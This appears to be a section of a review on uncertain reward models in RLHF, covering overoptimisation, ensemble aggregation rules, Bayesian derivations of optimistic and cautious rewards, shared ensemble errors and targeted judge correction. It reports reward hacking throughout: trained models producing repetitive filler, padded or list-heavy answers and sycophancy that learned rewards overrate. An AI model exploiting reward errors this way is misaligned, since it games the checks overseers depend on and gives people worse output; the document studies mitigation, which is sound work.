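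*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a follow-up to the epinet work on images, argues that joint predictions also show whether training on the unfamiliar examples would resolve the uncertainty. Training would resolve uncertainty about a new kind of animal, for example, but may never resolve it about a blurred photograph.

Sun and colleagues found higher reward uncertainty on unfamiliar text, but this does not show whether the increase matches the extra error. Testing that would require human answers on the same text.

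Optimising a learned reward causes a shift in the data that is harder to handle than a change of topic, because optimisation searches for items that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that agents still exploit misleading features when all members of an ensemble agree on them. The ensemble's disagreement is then low where its error is large, and a test set drawn in advance will rarely contain such items. To include them, a tester can train an agent on the learned reward, ask people to compare the behaviour it produces, and score the belief on their answers. In the spoon-feeding task, the test set would then have included behaviour that placed the spoon behind the person's head.

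## Optimising against an uncertain reward

Training an agent on a learned reward reinforces behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, as well as behaviour that people like. Generating many responses and keeping the top-scoring one also favours both, on a smaller scale.

### How a search finds the errors

Suppose the true quality of a language model's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error, even though the error averages zero over all responses.

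More searching still helps here, because quality rises with the score, though only half as fast. *Overoptimisation* is worse, because the learned reward keeps rising while the true preference for the results falls. It happens when some responses combine low quality with a large error, and such responses can be so rare that ordinary tests miss them.

The drift penalty in language-model training is usually α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/α), where r is its reward, and rescales. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a simplified example. A model almost always gives a good output, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally gives one of several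 bad outputs, with a true reward of −1. An automated judge mistakenly gives the bad outputs a positive score.

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad before training and the judge scores them 1. The judge's mean squared error on outputs sampled before training is then only 0.004. Training raises the share of bad outputs to 0.3% with α = 1, 13% with α = 0.2, and 96% with α = 0.1.

Yang and colleagues trained a small language model for a long time against a learned reward, then asked it to name a company that gives back to the community. It produced a long loop of phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality. The learned reward model scored this text 7.1, while a much larger reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

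### Four rules for one belief

A designer with a belief over reward functions can choose which of several numbers to optimise. Suppose the five members of an ensemble score response A at 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, and response B at 9, 9, 1, 9 and 9.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 7.4 | B |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus the spread | 4.35 | 3.82 | A |
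| Mean minus half the spread | 4.58 | 5.61 | B |
| Highest score (an optimistic rule) | 5 | 9 | B |

The winner under the third kind of rule changes when the multiple passes 0.83. With the mean, a few members that overrate a response can make it the winner. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but a single member that scores a good response too low can keep it from being chosen.

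If the belief is correct, choosing the response with the highest mean reward under it gives the highest reward on average, even when searching over many responses. In the example with 16 responses, Bayes' rule gives a response with score s an expected quality of s/2. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.25, which matches its actual quality on average. A correct belief also discounts the scores of unfamiliar responses more. If the error variance is 0.25 for a familiar response and 4 for an unfamiliar one, a score of 2 for the familiar response implies an expected quality of 1.6, while a score of 4 for the unfamiliar one implies only 0.8.

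An ensemble's mean does not correct for unfamiliar responses by returning to a prior, because its members extrapolate. A designer might still be cautious because a bad outcome could do far more harm than a good one would do good, or because they don't trust the learned belief about the reward. The second reason is usually stronger for neural network rewards, because ensemble disagreement tracked error only weakly in Gleave and Irving's test.

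### Why Bayesian averaging does not produce caution

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that, when the reward is uncertain, one standard derivation from Bayes' rule gives the opposite of the caution one might expect.

The derivation starts from a known reinterpretation of the training formula. The original model is the prior over responses, and a response with reward r is "optimal" with probability exp(r/α), where r is shifted so that its largest value is 0. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the response being optimal multiplies each response's prior probability by exp(r/α), up to normalisation, which gives the distribution that training aims for.

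Now let r be uncertain, with a distribution p for each response. The probability of the event becomes the average of exp(r/α) over p. Matching this to the original formula gives an effective reward of

r_opt = α · ln( average of exp(r/α) ).

Suppose p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The average is an integral whose exponent is r/α − (r − μ)²/(2σ²). Completing the square turns this into

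−(r − μ − σ²/α)² / (2σ²) + μ/α + σ²/(2α²).

The first part is another Gaussian, shifted upwards, and with its normalising constant it integrates to 1. What remains is exp( μ/α + σ²/(2α²) ), so

r_opt = μ + σ²/(2α).

Uncertainty therefore adds to the reward, because the exponential curves upwards and a possible reward above the mean raises the average more than one equally far below the mean reduces it. If a response is worth either 0 or 2 with equal probability and α = 1, the average of exp(0) and exp(2) is 4.19, and its logarithm is 1.43, above the mean reward of 1. One can also read the result as a mixture of the policies that would be best under each plausible reward function, with more weight on reward functions that allow higher scores.

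Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, under that choice of likelihood. If the designer instead maximises expected reward minus the drift penalty, the objective is linear in r, so the effective reward is μ, with no bonus. Neither this neutral rule nor the optimistic one that comes from averaging exp(r/α) penalises uncertainty.

### A cautious version and its assumptions

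For caution, Hahami and colleagues add an imaginary opponent. The opponent replaces the belief p with some other distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays α times the KL divergence between Q and p:

r_rob = minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + α · KL(Q, p) ].

The opponent's best choice is Q ∝ p · exp(−r/α), which tilts the belief towards low rewards. Substituting it back gives

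r_rob = −α · ln( average of exp(−r/α) ),

and for a Gaussian belief, μ − σ²/(2α), the mirror image of the optimistic value. When α is very large the opponent cannot move far from p, and the rule becomes the mean. As α approaches 0, the rule becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, the Gaussian formula is the familiar mean minus a multiple of the variance, with the multiple fixed at 1/(2α).

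Hahami and colleagues offer this as a default that needs no tuning, but their derivation uses α to limit both how far the language model drifts and how far the opponent can distort the belief. They acknowledge that the two limits need not be equal and say they tie them for simplicity. A designer who wants a different degree of caution still has to choose a number.

The Gaussian formula can also go badly wrong for a small ensemble with one dissenter, such as the five scores for response B.

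| α | Response A, exact | Response B, exact | Response B, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.79 | 6.81 | 6.76 |
| 1 | 4.70 | 2.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.59 | 1.80 | −5.40 |

At α = 0.5 the formula scores B far below 1, which is the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the formula for ensembles of three to ten members. They do so because the exact version is sensitive to a single low score, and so few members give little information about the belief's finer shape. Even the variance is uncertain by about 71% with five members. The paper has no experiments, only an illustration with ten invented scores, eight high and two low, so it explains how the existing rules relate but doesn't show which works best.

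Other methods also add caution as a separate step. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) updates a belief over the members of an ensemble and then reweights it conservatively, because the updated belief can still overestimate rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to output an interval for each response and uses the interval's width when training the language model.

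### What caution achieved in experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models. They followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces people in answering the comparisons and judging the results. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

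"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares a single reward model with three ensemble rules: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When each was used to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising against the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not.

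Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, removing it took a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between them grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the language model among responses the members agreed on, which helps to the extent that their agreement indicates accuracy. The design somewhat favours this outcome, because the gold model defines the truth and any bias it learned from human raters therefore counts as quality.

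Yang and colleagues used nearly the same set-up to test a Laplace approximation on the adapters of a 70-million-parameter reward model. They penalised each response's reward by a multiple of its standard deviation or variance. With the plain reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the program chose from more responses. Both penalties did considerably better, and about equally well. An ensemble without the Laplace approximation also did much better than the single model, and applying the approximation to every member improved it further. They conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only picking the best of many responses.

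Their formula for the combined method leaves out the uncertainty from disagreement between the members' means. It averages the members' variances and divides by the number of members, as if their errors were independent. If each member gave response B a variance of 0.25 around its own score, the combined variance would be 0.05, and B would keep almost its full mean score of 7.4 even though one member scored it 1.

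Instead of penalising uncertain responses, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to spread its answers over the plausible reward functions, in proportion to their weights. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on mathematics problems with rewards from several noisy judges, this was more robust than ordinary training, the lowest-score rule or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean.

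### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human comparisons. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed. They could therefore compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Members that differ only in fine-tuning tend to resemble one another.

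One experiment used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries for each Reddit post. It then used a larger reward model to estimate how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning (mean) | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining (mean) | 90.0% |

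The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less than what made its members differ. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the lowest score did worse overall, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task. In reinforcement learning, the judge's reward sometimes fell while the learned reward rose. This happened most with single models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Measured overoptimisation was greater with a second judge that had not been trained on the same comparisons.

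Even the best ensembles failed in several consistent ways, and in each case all the members rewarded the unwanted change. A chat assistant trained for helpfulness gave roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

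In the worked example, suppose people would rate a long, padded response C at 3, but every member overrates long answers and scores it 8. The mean, lowest and highest scores are then all 8. Because the spread is zero, a penalty of any size subtracts nothing, and C beats A under every rule in the table.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no calculation on the members' scores can solve this. If C were really worth 8 and the members had made no error, their scores would be identical. Only outside information, such as a person's answer, can separate the two cases. More members help only up to a point. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the mean of J members is

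1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J.

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce it to 0.6, and a million members reduce it to 0.5.

The same paper compared aggregation rules on 120 school mathematics problems, with five reward models choosing among 32 answers to each problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the answers the language model wrote were correct, so the test could not have detected a small advantage for the two cautious rules.

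Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate the same way. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness, and recommend methods that account for distance from the data, such as Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian processes.

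### Putting the correction into the prior

A prior is another source of outside information. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use one to discourage a reward model from relying on incidental features. They write the reward as

r = θ · Φ,

where θ lists how strongly each of many learned factors is present in a response, and Φ lists how much each factor counts, for all responses alike. Every entry of both lists is zero or positive, and both have priors that favour values near zero. The method fits a distribution to each list by variational inference. The distribution over θ represents answer noise, and the one over Φ represents epistemic uncertainty.

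The priors push the model to explain the comparisons with few factors, so a factor that helps on some comparisons but misleads on others tends to get a weight near zero. Duan and colleagues tested this on comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the new one. With 40,000 training comparisons, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. Selecting the best of many responses overoptimised the ordinary model, while the new one stayed consistent with a gold reward.

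The evidence from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training on the new reward. They preferred the trained model 51% of the time, preferred the original 31% of the time, and judged the rest ties. The training helped, but an ordinary reward model might have helped as well. On eight standard benchmarks, this model's average score rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, mostly because of a 39-point jump on one trivia test. A second starting model's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%.

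The prior favours using few factors but does not refer to length, so length could remain one of those factors in a dataset where longer answers nearly always won.

### Asking before optimising

The acquisition rules in earlier sections look for comparisons where the belief is uncertain, while the cautious rules here avoid uncertain responses. *RewardUQ* lists both among the main applications of uncertain reward models. They conflict only if a designer applies them at the same time. A language model that has learned to avoid uncertain responses will rarely produce any for people to judge, so responses that were uncertain at the start will stay uncertain.

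Response B shows how the order matters. Under the five members' scores, asking a person to compare A with B would yield about 0.57 bits of information. With β = 1 and equal starting weights, if the person picks A, Bayes' rule gives the dissenting member 93% of the belief, and B's mean falls from 7.4 to 1.6. If the person picks B, the dissenter keeps about 1% of the belief, and the mean rises to 8.9. Either answer settles most of the disagreement about B, which a cautious rule would only have avoided. The lowest-score rule also has a weakness here, because it ignores the weights and would still give B a 1 after the person had picked it.

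So it makes sense to seek out uncertainty about the reward while people are still providing comparisons, and to penalise the remaining uncertainty once they stop. This process can run for several rounds, with a cautious version of the model in use while another explores.

Neither stage helps with response C. By the ensemble's estimate, comparing C with A would yield only 0.003 bits of information, because all five members assign a high probability to C winning.

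The method of Dandapanthula and colleagues could catch such an error, because it looks where the optimiser goes instead of where the members disagree. It has four steps:

1. Train the language model against the current judge, or work out what that training would produce.
2. Draw outputs from the result, with extra weight on its less probable ones.
3. Have experts score these outputs, and use the scores to correct the judge.
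4. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

In the stylised example, if 0.1% of outputs are bad, experts who score ordinary outputs would need roughly a thousand times as many labels to find them. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with the targeted outputs reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary outputs left the reward hacking in place. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a fixed distance of the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say usually can't be checked.
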